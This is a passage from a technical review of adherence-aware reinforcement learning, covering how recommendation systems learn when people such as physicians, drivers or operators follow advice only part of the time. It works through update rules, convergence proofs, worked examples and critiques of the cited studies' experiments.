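The price of this simplicity is slow learning. The gap between two recommendations is $\theta$ times the gap between the two actions: 0.07 instead of 0.10 in the example. At the adherence of 0.13 implied by the sepsis study, the gap shrinks to about an eighth. The number of observations needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of its size, so the learner needs roughly 59 times as many recommendations as it would with full adherence. A table indexed by the implemented action needs people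 to try the action, which 13% of them do when advised, so it needs about 8 times as many. (Both figures assume that outcomes are equally noisy in the two cases, which is only roughly true.)

The learner can also update the implemented-action table after an override. If it recommends 10 units and the physician gives 8, the outcome is a valid observation of the effect of 8 units. A log of these observations remains useful when the staff change because it records how patients respond to doses, not how one physician responded to advice. Given a new $\theta$, the learner can replay the old log and recompute the table.

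In exchange, the learner needs $\theta$ and the baseline policy to predict what will happen at the next step. It also requires $\theta$ to be the same for every recommendation. If people follow some recommendations more readily than others, the action with the highest $Q_\theta$ may not be the best one to recommend, whereas a table of recommendation values already accounts for the difference.

### Adherence-aware Q-learning, line by line

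Faros and colleagues index by the implemented action and estimate $\theta$ during learning. They assume that the learner knows the baseline policy and that this policy is deterministic, so $b(s)$ denotes the baseline action in state $s$. Each step of the algorithm goes as follows.

1. The learner observes state $s$ and recommends an action.
2. The person takes action $a$, which is either the recommendation or $b(s)$. The learner sees $a$, the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$.
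3. The learner updates its estimate of adherence. If it has $n$ earlier observations, the new estimate is

$$\hat\theta \leftarrow \frac{n\,\hat\theta + Y}{n+1}$$

where $Y$ is 1 if the person followed the recommendation and 0 otherwise. After seven recommendations followed out of ten, $\hat\theta$ is 0.7. One more followed recommendation raises it to $8/11$, or about 0.73.

4. The learner updates the entry for the action taken:

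$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\Big\{\hat\theta\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big] + (1-\hat\theta)\big[r + \gamma\, Q(s',b(s'))\big] - Q(s,a)\Big\}$$

The reward appears twice, with weights that add up to 1, so the target is simply

$$r + \gamma\Big[\hat\theta \max_{a'} Q(s',a') + (1-\hat\theta)\, Q(s',b(s'))\Big]$$

Standard Q-learning puts all the weight on the maximum Q-value in the next state. This update gives that maximum only a fraction $\hat\theta$ of the weight, and the rest goes to the value of the action the person would take there out of habit. The current action needs no such weighting because the person has already taken it.

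When $\theta$ is known, this is the rule that Shani and colleagues call Expected α-Q-learning. They trace it to work by John (1994) and by Littman and colleagues (1997). The letter by Faros and colleagues adds the human interpretation and the running estimate of $\theta$.

Now apply it to the five-state example at $\theta = 0.7$. Suppose the learner already has the right entries for State 2, which are 1.1 for going on to State 4 and 0.1 for the habitual move to State 5. A person moves from State 1 to State 2 and receives no reward on the way. Standard Q-learning computes the target

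$$0 + 0.5 \times 1.1 = 0.55$$

while the adherence-aware rule computes

$$0 + 0.5 \times (0.7 \times 1.1 + 0.3 \times 0.1) = 0.40$$

Both rules give 0.50 for the move to State 3, because habit and advice agree there. So standard Q-learning recommends State 2, while the adherence-aware rule recommends State 3, which matches the planning result in the previous section.

If the entry for State 2 starts at 0.55 and the learning rate is 0.1, four visits bring it below 0.50, and the learner switches its advice to State 3. If the learner never explores, nobody visits State 2 again, and the entry stays at about 0.498 instead of falling to 0.40. This error is harmless because the advice is right. Starting the entry for a good action too low does more damage, because a learner that always recommends the action it currently rates highest may never correct the entry.

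### Why the values settle

Leave the estimation of $\theta$ aside for a moment and define the operator that takes one table $Q$ and returns the table of expected targets:

$$(TQ)(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\Big[\theta \max_{a'} Q(s',a') + (1-\theta)\, Q(s',b(s'))\Big]$$

Take any two tables $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, and let $d$ be the largest difference between corresponding entries. In any state $s'$, the two maxima differ by at most $d$, because raising every entry by at most $d$ can't raise the largest entry by more than $d$. The two baseline entries also differ by at most $d$. The bracket therefore differs by at most $\theta d + (1-\theta)d = d$. The rewards cancel, averaging over $s'$ can't enlarge the difference, and the discount factor multiplies it by $\gamma$. So

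$$\max_{s,a} \big|(TQ_1)(s,a) - (TQ_2)(s,a)\big| \le \gamma\, d$$

In other words, $T$ is a *contraction*. Each application multiplies the distance between any two tables by at most $\gamma$, so $T$ leaves exactly one table unchanged, namely $Q_\theta$. The same argument works for a random baseline, with $Q(s',b(s'))$ replaced by the average of $Q(s',\cdot)$ over the baseline's actions.

A learner sees single outcomes instead of expected targets, so it also needs the noise to average out. Wu (2022), in lecture slides, gives the standard conditions for Q-learning. Every state-action pair must occur infinitely often, and for each pair the learning rates must sum to infinity while their squares have a finite sum. A rate of $1/k$ on the $k$-th visit meets the learning-rate conditions. Shani and colleagues prove that the expected rule converges under the same learning-rate conditions.

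Replacing $\theta$ with $\hat\theta$ changes the target by at most $\gamma\,|\hat\theta - \theta|$ times the largest gap between the best entry and the baseline entry in any state. The entries stay bounded, so this error vanishes if $\hat\theta$ converges to $\theta$. If $\hat\theta$ converges to some other number, the table still settles, but on the best advice for a person with that other level of adherence. In the five-state example, someone with $\theta = 0.88$ and an estimate of 0.92 would get the wrong advice indefinitely. (The next section takes up how such a bias arises.)

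It is harder to ensure that every pair occurs when a person chooses the actions than when a program does. A program that picks actions uniformly at random will eventually try all of them, but a person with a fixed habit takes either the recommended action or the habitual one. Any other action gets tried only if the learner recommends it and the person agrees. On a hospital ward, that means recommending a dose that the learner doesn't currently estimate to be best.

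There is also a problem with the proof as Faros and colleagues print it in the preprint of their letter. Its target is

$$\theta \max_{a'}\big[r(s,a') + \gamma\, Q(s',a')\big] + (1-\theta)\big[r(s,b) + \gamma\, Q(s',b)\big]$$

The printed target does not match the update rule. It uses the rewards for the recommended and baseline actions, while the update uses the reward for the action the person took. The target also uses the same $a'$ for the reward in the current state and the action in the next state.

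This difference can prevent the learner from finding the best action. Suppose a problem has a single state, where pressing button A earns 10 and pressing button B earns nothing. Under the update rule, the entry for A ends up exactly 10 higher than the entry for B. The printed target omits the reward for the button the person pressed, so both entries come out equal and the learner has no basis for recommending A. The printed operator is still a contraction, since the rewards cancel in the proof either way, but its fixed point is the wrong table.

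The two targets are identical when the reward depends only on the state, as in the five-state example. The slip seems to be confined to the proof, because a later paper on lane changes, which shares an author with the letter and adopts its algorithm, uses the observed reward in both terms. The simplified operator above fixes the proof.

### The shop and the machine

Faros and colleagues tested the algorithm on two simulated problems, with true adherence of 0.7 in the main runs and a discount factor of 0.9.

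In the inventory problem, a shop owner decides how many units of each product to order. Stock and orders each range from 0 to 100, and demand is uniformly random over the same range. The reward is sales income minus ordering and holding costs. The owner habitually follows an $(s,S)$ rule, a standard policy that orders when stock falls below a threshold. In the other problem, as in Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's simulation, an operator decides whether to repair a machine. The operator habitually waits unless the machine is broken or in short repair.

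The adherence-aware learner earned a higher average reward than regular Q-learning and the baseline in both problems. When Faros and colleagues varied $\theta$, the learner's advantage over the baseline was slight up to 0.5, and above 0.5 it beat both alternatives. The theory predicts the slight advantage at low $\theta$, since advice that people rarely follow can't change much. At $\theta = 1$, however, the adherence-aware rule is identical to standard Q-learning, so any advantage over regular Q-learning there would have to come from noise.

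The plots are weak evidence of convergence. For a single product, the inventory table has $101 \times 101 = 10{,}201$ entries, and the run lasted 10,000 steps, so it could not have visited every entry. Faros and colleagues tracked the value of the initial state, which can level off while most of the table has not been updated. The table for the machine problem has 20 entries, and that run lasted 100 steps, or about five visits per entry on average.

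The learning rate was a constant 0.9, which breaks the step-size condition because the squares of the rates add up to infinity. At that rate, each entry is 90% the latest target, 9% the one before, and so on. If successive targets are independent, the entry stays about 90% as noisy as a single target, however long the run. The high rate does no harm where each action has one fixed outcome, but it matters in the shop, where demand can be anything from 0 to 100.

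The machine problem also differs from the original in that the letter's preprint gives a reward of 20 for a long repair, where Grand-Clément and Pauphilet use 10. At 20, a machine in long repair earns as much as a working one, so the results aren't comparable with the losses in the previous section. In both problems, the simulated human follows the recommendation with a fixed probability and otherwise acts on a known habit. The simulations therefore test whether the algorithm works when its model of the person is exactly correct.

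### What unchanged algorithms learn

Standard Q-learning is unaffected by deviations from its recommendations only if the log records the actions people actually took. In that case, it learns the value of the best policy for someone who always complies, regardless of what people did during training.

SARSA, named after the sequence state, action, reward, state, action, replaces the maximum in the target with the value of the next action in the log. The *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) explains that SARSA learns the value of the policy being executed, including its exploration. If the log records the implemented actions, this is the effective policy. In State 2 of the example, the next action leads to State 4 in 70% of cases and to State 5 in the rest, so the average target is the adherence-aware one. SARSA reaches this target without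 estimating $\theta$ or modeling the baseline. However, its targets are noisier, and it needs fresh data collected under the current advice, so old hospital records are of little use.

Combining the adherence-aware target with a log of recommended actions causes a subtler error. The log already reflects the human's deviations, and the target accounts for them again. For a deterministic baseline, the value of each next state works out to $\theta^2$ times the value of the best action plus $1-\theta^2$ times the value of the baseline action. The learner therefore plans for a person who follows advice with probability $\theta^2$ instead of $\theta$. In the five-state example, it switches to the route through State 2 only when $\theta^2$ exceeds 0.9, which raises the threshold for $\theta$ from 0.9 to about 0.949.

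The table gives the entries for State 1 when true adherence is 0.7, assuming each method has converged and exploration has faded out.

| Method | Action in the log | Entry for State 2 | Entry for State 3 | Adherence it plans for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Implemented | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Q-learning | Recommended | 0.43 | 0.50 | $\theta$ |
| SARSA | Implemented | 0.40 | 0.50 | $\theta$ |
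| SARSA | Recommended | 0.43 | 0.50 | $\theta$ |
| Adherence-aware | Implemented | 0.40 | 0.50 | $\theta$ |
| Adherence-aware | Recommended | 0.36 | 0.50 | $\theta^2$ |

Only the first row has the wrong recommendation here. A designer who can't obtain $\theta$ or the baseline can therefore simply log recommendations and run ordinary Q-learning, or log implemented actions and run SARSA.

*Policy-gradient* methods adjust the recommendation policy directly, without a table of values, making an action more likely in proportion to the return that followed it. This works unchanged if the log holds recommended actions, because the human is again part of the environment. With implemented actions it can fail badly. Suppose 10 units yields a return of 1.0, 8 units yields 0.9, the physician's habit is 8 units and $\theta = 0.5$. Half of all cases are then habitual doses of 8 units, and each pushes the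 learner towards recommending 8. Starting from even odds, the correct gradient for recommending 10 units is $+0.0125$, but the one computed from implemented actions is about $-0.21$, so the learner ends up recommending 8 units. Subtracting the average return from each reward, a common way to reduce noise, happens to restore the right direction in this example. The general remedy is to differentiate $\log \pi_{\text{eff}}$ instead of $\log \pi_{\text{rec}}$, which requires $\theta$ and the baseline policy.

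### Neural networks in place of tables

A table can't cover every possible reading when speeds or glucose levels are continuous, so a neural network estimates the values instead. A deep Q-network trains on a *replay buffer*, a store of past steps, so the choice between the two kinds of log determines what the buffer stores.

Shani and colleagues tested both versions on five Atari games, picked because one wrong move can end the game, and replaced 1% of actions at random. For the surrogate version, they stored the chosen action instead of the applied one and changed nothing else. It scored higher than the standard network during training in all five games, though only barely in Breakout. In Riverraid it reached 11,476 points against 8,602. The expected version did less well, and in Frostbite it fell below the standard network, with 794 points against 1,191. The surrogate version therefore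 did better in practice, although it learns more slowly in theory and they could not prove that its simple form converges. The deviations in these tests were rare and uniformly random, which makes them very different from a physician's habits.

A similar comparison on simulated robot bodies added Gaussian noise to each movement, which is a fair model of a person who roughly follows a suggested dose or speed. The surrogate version again beat the standard method in training on all six tasks. Under the mixture model, if the advice is optimal for one level of adherence and the person follows it more often than that, the return can't fall. This guarantee doesn't hold with Gaussian noise, where a person who follows the same advice more precisely can do worse.

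*AI Recommendation Systems for Lane-Changing Using Adherence-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Bang and Malikopoulos, 2025) is the most direct test of the adherence-aware target with a neural network. The system advises a driver to move left, move right or stay in lane, using the positions and speeds of the car and five neighbours. The reward favours a target speed and penalises unsafe gaps, pointless lane changes and missed chances to change lanes. The system was trained for 3,000 episodes on a 300-metre stretch of four-lane freeway in CARLA, a driving simulator. The simulated driver followed half of the recommendations and otherwise changed lanes only when traffic was slow.

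| Source of advice | Mean speed (km/h) | Time on the road (s) | Cost of pointless lane changes | Cost of unsafe gaps | Total reward, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline driver) | 23.47 | 38.83 | −29.50 | −150.78 | 265.97 |
| Regular network | 29.56 | 35.05 | −22.69 | −198.62 | 600.79 |
| Adherence-aware network | 31.02 | 34.65 | −3.29 | −179.17 | 874.9 |

In one scene, the regular system recommended staying in lane, but the driver moved left into congestion. The adherence-aware system recommended moving right, so that a single deviation could not take the driver into the congested lane. The same reasoning keeps people out of State 2.

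The size of the benefit is less clear. Travel time fell by 10.8% relative to the baseline driver, but by only 0.4 seconds, or 1.1%, relative to the regular network. Sun and colleagues report a 31.33% gain in total reward over regular reinforcement learning. That is the difference divided by the adherence-aware total; divided by the regular network's total, it is 45.6%. Neither percentage means much, because they shifted the rewards by a constant, and a different constant would change both. The adherence-aware total also doesn't match the sum of its parts, 942.37, while the other two totals match theirs to within rounding.

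Sun and colleagues write that partial compliance acts as a random disturbance when the regular network trains. If that network stored recommended actions, it was already learning the surrogate MDP and should have reached equally good advice with enough data. The gap would then measure how much faster a network learns with the adherence-aware target. If the regular network stored implemented actions, it was learning to advise a fully compliant driver, and more training would not have closed the gap.

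## Estimating how often, and where, the human follows advice

The adherence-aware update requires a value for $\theta$, which Faros and colleagues estimate with a running average of how often the person follows the advice. This estimate is unreliable when the learner recommends what the person would have done anyway. If a physician's usual dose is 8 units and the learner recommends 8, the physician gives 8 whether or not they read the recommendation.

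### When advice and habit coincide

Faros and colleagues assume a deterministic baseline so that the learner can tell a followed recommendation from a habitual action. But when the two actions are the same, both labels apply, and their letter doesn't say which one to record. Suppose such steps make up a fraction $q$ of the total and the learner counts them as adherence. The estimate then tends to

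$$\theta + (1-\theta)\,q$$

With a true $\theta$ of 0.7 and $q = 0.6$, this comes to 0.88. Counting the same steps as refusals also gives a wrong estimate, which tends to $(1-q)\theta$, or 0.28. More data doesn't correct either error.

Even a small bias can push the estimate past the breakpoint of 0.9 in the five-state example. If the human's own choice matches the recommendation on a third of the steps, the estimate for someone with a true $\theta$ of 0.88 is 0.92.

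The bias also depends on what the learner recommends, which creates a feedback loop. Suppose a person in the same example has $\theta = 0.7$, and only the two decisions in each run that offer a choice are counted. While the learner recommends the baseline, the recommended and baseline actions always match, so every label is 1 and the estimate climbs. Once it passes 0.9, the learner switches to the route through State 2. Only about 75% of the labels are then 1, so the estimate falls until the learner switches back. If the learner's other values are right, the estimate eventually hovers around 0.9, and the learner gives the wrong advice in about four runs in ten.

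Counting only the steps where the recommended action differs from the baseline action fixes this. The estimate then tends to 0.7, as it should.

A subtler problem remains, because a learner that recommends the baseline collects no countable steps. Someone with $\theta = 0.95$ is better advised to take the route through State 2, but has a 37% chance of refusing at least one of the first nine countable recommendations. The first such refusal takes the estimate below 0.9, so the learner switches to recommending the baseline and the estimate never changes again.

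### Following advice and matching it

With a random baseline, the learner can't sort steps into those that coincide and those that don't. But if it knows the baseline policy, it can recover $\theta$ by rearranging the formula for the match rate $m$ from the first section:

$$m = \theta + (1-\theta)\,b, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta = \frac{m-b}{1-b}$$

where $b = \pi_{\text{base}}(a \mid s)$ is the probability of the recommended action without advice. If $b = 1$, the formula divides by zero, which is the coincidence problem again.

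The closer $b$ is to 1, the less information each observation gives about $\theta$. For $\theta = 0.7$, the learner needs about 14 times as many observations at $b = 0.9$ as at $b = 0$ to estimate $\theta$ equally well, even if it knows $b$ exactly. Errors in $b$ also change the estimate of $\theta$. The sepsis study's estimate of about 0.13 relies on a match rate of 33% without advice, and would drop to about 0.06 if the true rate were 38%.

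Chen and colleagues use "adherence level" to mean the match rate $m$, not $\theta$. Their model makes the same predictions as the mixture model whenever $m$ is at least $b$ and the two rates satisfy the formula above, so a designer can then use either model.

Using a match rate of 0.88 as $\theta$ in the mixture formula is an error because it counts the habitual matches twice. The match rate is easier to measure than $\theta$ because it only requires counting matches. However, it changes whenever the baseline does, so a new physician with different habits has a different match rate even if they are just as willing to take advice.

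McLaughlin and Sinchaisri define a compliance function $\psi(a \mid a^0)$, the probability that a person whose own choice would be $a^0$ accepts a recommendation of $a$. The function can represent a physician who will move from 8 units to 10 but not from 12 to 10. When $a^0$ and $a$ are the same, $\psi$ cannot be estimated from data, but the planner doesn't need it because the person takes the same action whether or not they accept the recommendation.

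### Withholding advice at random

Separating habit from compliance requires seeing what people do without advice. McLaughlin and Sinchaisri propose using data in which the system sometimes gave recommendations and sometimes didn't. The cases without advice show the baseline policy directly. In the cases with advice, anyone who takes an action $a^0$ other than the recommended $a$ must have chosen $a^0$ on their own and then refused the recommendation:

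$$\Pr(a^0 \mid \text{advice } a) = \pi_{\text{base}}(a^0)\,\bigl[1-\psi(a \mid a^0)\bigr]$$

Suppose the learner recommends 10 units in a random half of similar cases and nothing in the rest. Dividing by the baseline probability gives the refusal rate.

| Dose given | Without advice | With advice of 10 units | Share who accept the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 units | 60% | 24% | 60% |
| 10 units | 30% | 68% | cannot be known |
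| 12 units | 10% | 8% | 20% |

The match rate is 68%, but 30% of physicians would have given 10 units anyway. Of the other 70%, 54% accept the advice, and most of those who accept would otherwise have given 8 units. In practice there are too many histories to fill in such a table for each one, so McLaughlin and Sinchaisri suggest fitting a model, such as a logistic regression, to predict acceptance from features of the history, the recommendation and the baseline action.

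The division is valid only if the two groups of cases are alike. A system that stays silent in easy cases makes the baseline look better than it is. The paper accepts A/B tests, gradual rollouts and system downtime as sources of variation, but only A/B tests guarantee comparable groups. A gradual rollout compares earlier patients with later ones, and downtime may coincide with busy periods.

If withholding advice is unacceptable, varying it can also provide an estimate of $\theta$. Under the mixture model with one $\theta$ for all recommendations, the physician gives 10 units with probability $\theta + (1-\theta)b$ when the learner recommends 10, and with probability $(1-\theta)b$ when it recommends something else. The difference between these probabilities is $\theta$, so rates of 68% and 14%, for example, give an estimate of 0.54.

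It also matters whether the learner withholds advice for a whole trajectory or only at single steps. McLaughlin and Sinchaisri describe whole trajectories without recommendations. In the five-state example, nobody visits State 2 without advice, so such trajectories never reveal the bad habit there. Faros and colleagues argue that observation over a finite period is enough to determine the baseline, but this is true only for states that people reach. To find out what people do by habit in State 2, the learner has to guide them there and then withhold advice.

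McLaughlin and Sinchaisri apply their framework to a game in which 490 people drove an electric car along a route and decided where to stop and how much to charge. They estimate the baseline from the first two rounds, when players received no advice. Players charged too much at the start, to 38% on average when 28% was best, and too little at a later stop, to 22% instead of 49%. Because the rounds without advice always came first, improvement through practice would look like compliance with the advice.

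Their measure of compliance is also closer to a match rate. It counts any action that loses at most five minutes relative to the best one, so it includes good decisions that players would have made anyway. Players who received precise instructions scored 82% during the advised rounds and still scored 52% in the round after the advice stopped. If 52% is roughly what they would have scored without advice, the formula above gives a $\theta$ of about 0.63.

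### Learning with an optimistic estimate

To keep the learner from getting stuck after one early refusal, UCB-ADherence, an algorithm by Chen and colleagues, plans with the highest adherence that the data still allow. (UCB stands for "upper confidence bound".) It assumes that the transition probabilities, the rewards and the baseline policy are known, so only the match rates $\theta(s,a)$ are unknown.

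1. Set the upper bound $\bar\theta(s,a)$ to 1 for every state and recommendation.
2. Compute the best advice as if $\bar\theta$ were the true adherence.
3. Give that advice for one episode and record which recommendations the person's actions matched.
4. Update the match rates and their upper bounds, then return to step 2.

In its simplest form, the bound is

$$\bar\theta(s,a) = \min\left\{1,\;\; \hat\theta(s,a) + 2\sqrt{\frac{\log(12SAT/\delta)}{n(s,a)}}\right\}$$

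where $\hat\theta(s,a)$ is the observed match rate, $n(s,a)$ is the number of times the learner has recommended $a$ in state $s$, $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, $T$ is the planned number of episodes and $\delta$ is the accepted probability of failure. The margin is wide for a recommendation the learner has rarely made, so the planner treats it as promising and tries it. If people decline it, the bound falls and the planner moves on.

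This works only if overestimating adherence also overestimates the achievable return. Otherwise the planner could undervalue good advice and never test it. Chen and colleagues prove this with an argument like the one for a single $\theta$. Suppose two people each take an action 30% of the time without advice. When advised to take it, one does so 60% of the time and the other 90%. If the learner advises the second person half the time and stays silent otherwise, that person takes the action with probability $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.6$, the same as the first person when advised. The learner can therefore do at least as well with the second person as with the first.

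The proof assumes that advice never makes an action less likely. The proposition doesn't state this condition, but it is false without it. For example, a contrary person might press the good button 20% of the time and the bad one 80% without advice. Recommending the good button has no effect, but when the learner recommends the bad one, they press it only 10% of the time. The learner can then get the good button pressed 90% of the time by recommending the bad one. If the match rate for the bad button rises from 10% to 50%, the learner can get the good button pressed at most 50% of the time.

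The guarantee for UCB-ADherence limits the number of episodes in which its advice falls more than $\epsilon$ short of the best. With $H$ steps per episode and leaving out constants and logarithms, that number is at most of order

$$\frac{H^2S^2A}{\epsilon^2} \qquad\text{compared with}\qquad \frac{H^3S^2A}{\epsilon^2}$$

for a generic algorithm by Dann and Brunskill (2015) applied to the same problem. The saved factor of $H$ comes from pooling. The person's habits may change from one step of the episode to the next, so the generic method has to treat the same state at step 3 and at step 7 as two different states. UCB-ADherence assumes that adherence is the same at every step and combines the observations.

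Chen and colleagues tested UCB-ADherence on a version of Flappy Bird played on a 7-by-20 grid. At each step the bird moves forward one cell and either up one, up two or down one. Stars earn a point, and hitting a wall ends the game. One simulated player chases stars and the other avoids walls, and both look only one column ahead. They follow advice with probability 0.9, or 0.7 when the advice is to go up two cells. UCB-ADherence had lower regret (the total shortfall from the best advice) than EULER, a strong general-purpose algorithm by Zanette and Brunskill (2019).

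The result is weak evidence about pooling. The bird always moves forward, so it can be in a given cell at only one step of the game, which leaves nothing to pool. A more likely explanation is that UCB-ADherence started with the map, the rewards and the player's habits, while EULER had to learn from scratch how the game responds to advice. Chen and colleagues also credit the algorithm's use of information about the problem.

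They also found lower regret when adherence was 0.8 than when it was 0.4, and suggest that a player who complies more often makes fewer mistakes of their own. But regret compares the learner's advice with the best advice for the same player, and that player's mistakes lower the return in both cases. The starting value of 1 may explain more of the difference, since it is much closer to 0.8 than to 0.4.

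The theoretical margins shrink slowly. Suppose a game of this size has 10,000 planned episodes and $\delta = 0.05$, and the person has followed 900 of 1,000 recommendations of one action in one state. Even with the tightest of the three margins the algorithm computes, the upper bound on the adherence rate is still above 0.98. The learner would therefore keep planning for near-perfect adherence long after the data supported an estimate of about 0.9.

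### Planning on the lowest plausible rate

A hospital about to use a fixed plan can instead design it for the lowest adherence it considers plausible, because Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's results on hostile adherence guarantee at least the planned return at any higher rate.

Suppose a ward has followed 34 of 40 countable recommendations in the five-state example. The estimate of $\theta$ is 0.85, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.71 to 0.93. An optimistic learner uses 0.93, which is above the breakpoint of 0.9, and recommends the route through State 2. A cautious planner uses 0.71 and recommends the baseline. Compared with the baseline, the route gains 0.014 per run if $\theta$ is 0.93 and loses 0.067 if it is 0.71.

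During learning, an overestimate of how often people follow advice corrects itself, because the learner gives the advice, people decline it, and the estimate falls. An underestimate can last forever because the learner stops giving the advice that would disprove it, so the upper bound is the better choice at this stage. Once the plan is fixed, nothing corrects an overestimate and people keep ending up in State 5, which makes the lower bound safer to use.

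Optimism also has a drawback that appears in the theory only as regret. Every trial of the route sends someone into State 2, and when that person is a patient, a designer may prefer to accept slower learning.

McLaughlin and Sinchaisri propose a similar rule for replacing one recommendation policy with another. The designer computes a confidence interval for the new policy's return, allowing for errors in both the baseline and the compliance function. The new policy replaces the current one only if the lower end of the interval exceeds the current policy's estimated return by a set margin. This rule protects against overestimating the new policy's return but ignores uncertainty about the current policy's return. An interval for the difference between the two returns would be more informative, especially since an error in the estimated baseline affects both.

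The same caution applies to the baseline policy. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet propose planning for the worst baseline in a plausible set. This approach is most conservative where there are no records. If nothing is known about State 2, the planner has to assume that people there habitually go to State 5, which happens to be true in the example. If they habitually went to State 4 instead, the route would earn 0.535 at $\theta = 0.7$, and the cautious planner would lose 0.035 by recommending the baseline.

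### Predicting who complies and what the rest do

In *Route Recommendations for Traffic Management Under Learned Partial Driver Compliance*, Bang, Cho and colleagues (2025) predict compliance separately for each driver. Their system first computes the traffic flow that would minimise total travel time. It then recommends routes that bring the expected number of cars on each road, allowing for drivers who ignore the advice, as close as possible to that flow.

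The predictions come from a random forest, a collection of decision trees that sort past trips by features such as origin, destination and route length. Each tree predicts the share of drivers who complied in similar trips, and the forest averages these shares. After training on 200 days of simulated choices, the forest correctly predicted whether drivers would comply about 86% of the time. Accuracy is a poor guide here, because a model that always predicted compliance would do equally well if 86% of drivers complied. The planner needs accurate probabilities, and a plot of predicted against actual compliance rates suggests that the forest provided them.

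The system must also estimate where the other drivers go, and it assumes that they choose among the remaining routes at random. The simulated drivers instead weighed time, tolls and risk, and favoured the routes where the combined total was lowest.

| Source of advice | Difference from the ideal flow | Total travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance known exactly | 95.0 | 0.0944 |
| Compliance learned | 105.2 | 0.0945 |
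| Full compliance assumed | 115.6 | 0.0947 |
| No advice | 912.4 | 0.1631 |

Learning compliance rates closed about half the gap in traffic flow between assuming full compliance and knowing the true rates. But it cut travel time by only 0.2%, and even perfect knowledge would have cut it by only 0.3%. In this network, nearly all the benefit came from giving advice at all. Bang and colleagues expect larger gains in more complex networks with more varied drivers, but they didn't test this.

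Compliance can also depend on what has happened recently. Dave, Bang and Malikopoulos (2024), in *A Framework for Effective AI Recommendations in Cyber-Physical-Human Systems*, give the person a hidden internal state, such as motivation or confidence, that changes over time and affects how they respond to advice. The learner can't see this state and has to infer it. (Trust is another example, and brings problems of its own when the advice itself changes it.)

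The test case is a lazy machine operator. When motivated, the operator follows 97% of recommendations to produce, inspect or do a major repair, but never does a minor repair and keeps producing instead. After a major repair, the operator loses motivation for one step and almost always produces. An average adherence rate would miss both patterns.

Dave and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict the operator's action from the latest observation of the machine, the new recommendation and whether the operator had followed the last two. Over 20 steps, a plan based on these predictions earned an average reward of 14.47, compared with 0.73 for a plan that assumed full compliance. Under a different reward function, in which running a badly worn machine carries no penalty, the two plans earned almost the same, 38.07 and 38.01. Training took 10,000 simulated runs of 50 steps each, or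 half a million recommendations, far more than any real operator could respond to.

The paper also bounds the loss from an imperfect model. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest error in the predicted probability of any set of actions. The return then falls short of the best by at most

$$4\varepsilon\left[r_{\max} + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^t\,(V_{\max} + r_{\max})\right]$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward and $V_{\max}$ is an upper bound on the planner's values. This shows that better predictions give a better guarantee, but the guarantee itself is weak. In the machine example with 10 steps, $\gamma = 0.95$ and $r_{\max} = 3$, even setting $V_{\max}$ as low as the 8.22 that the plan earned allows a loss of almost 18 at $\varepsilon = 0.05$.

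The theory also has a slip in its printed rule for updating the learner's belief about the hidden state, which uses the recommendation and the next observation but leaves out what the person did. The learner should take the person's action into account, because an operator who has just ignored a recommended major repair is probably unmotivated. The network in the experiment does use this action, so the slip doesn't affect its results.

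### Learning responses from private logs

Ma and colleagues estimate the average loss that follows each recommendation, whatever people do in response. Their model has no baseline policy or $\theta$. They are also concerned with privacy, because anyone who reads a log of overrides can see how individual drivers or patients behave.

In their system, a trusted server keeps the log and adds random noise to each action before sending it to the learner. The learner rounds the noisy value to the nearest possible action, which is sometimes the wrong one. The noise distribution is known, so the learner can correct for these errors on average. Suppose there are two actions with losses of 0 and 1, and the noise swaps them 20% of the time. The learner replaces the losses with $-1/3$ and $4/3$. If the true action has a loss of 0, the average corrected loss is $0.8 \times (-1/3) + 0.2 \times 4/3 = 0$,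 and if it has a loss of 1, the average is 1. The corrected losses are more spread out, so the learner needs more samples to reach the same precision.

The algorithm uses both kinds of bound. It repeatedly queries the log for the recommendation with the best optimistic estimate. When the queries run out, it returns the recommendation with the best pessimistic estimate.

If the designer knows that people deviate from any recommendation at most a fraction $\bar\kappa$ of the time, they can discard some recommendations before looking at any data. Let $r_0$ be the action with the lowest loss if people always complied, $\Delta(r)$ the extra loss from action $r$, and $D$ the difference between the largest and smallest losses. The designer can discard $r$ if

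$$(1-\bar\kappa)\,\Delta(r) > \bar\kappa\, D$$

The rule compares the best case for $r$, where everyone who ignores it takes the best action, with the worst case for $r_0$, where everyone who ignores it takes the worst action. If $r$ still does worse than $r_0$, it can't be the best recommendation.

Ma and colleagues tested the method on a simulated driver who follows another car at 23 metres per second with a gap of 35 metres. The system recommends one of five accelerations, from $-1$ to $1$ m/s². An acceleration of 0.5 has the lowest loss if the driver complies. Drivers who ignore that recommendation, however, usually brake at $-1$, the worst of the five, while those who ignore a recommendation of 0 usually accelerate at 1. The losses and response rates in the paper give these expected losses for the two recommendations:

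| Adherence (match rate) | Recommend 0 | Recommend 0.5 | Left after screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.916 | 1.023 | All five |
| 0.65 | 0.905 | 0.949 | All except $-1$ |
| 0.80 | 0.897 | 0.894 | 0, 0.5 and 1 |
| 0.90 | 0.891 | 0.857 | 0.5 |

The best recommendation changes from 0 to 0.5 at an adherence of about 0.79. Under the mixture model with a single $\theta$, the best recommendation in a one-step problem like this would be 0.5 at every adherence level. It changes here because the recommendation affects what people do even when they don't follow it. A designer who measured only how often drivers comply would miss this effect.

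The table also shows that learning can improve the advice only at the two lower levels, because a system that ignores compliance always recommends 0.5, which is already the best choice at 0.80 and 0.90. At 0.80, the two recommendations are so close that they are hard for the algorithm to distinguish, but for the same reason a mistake does very little harm.

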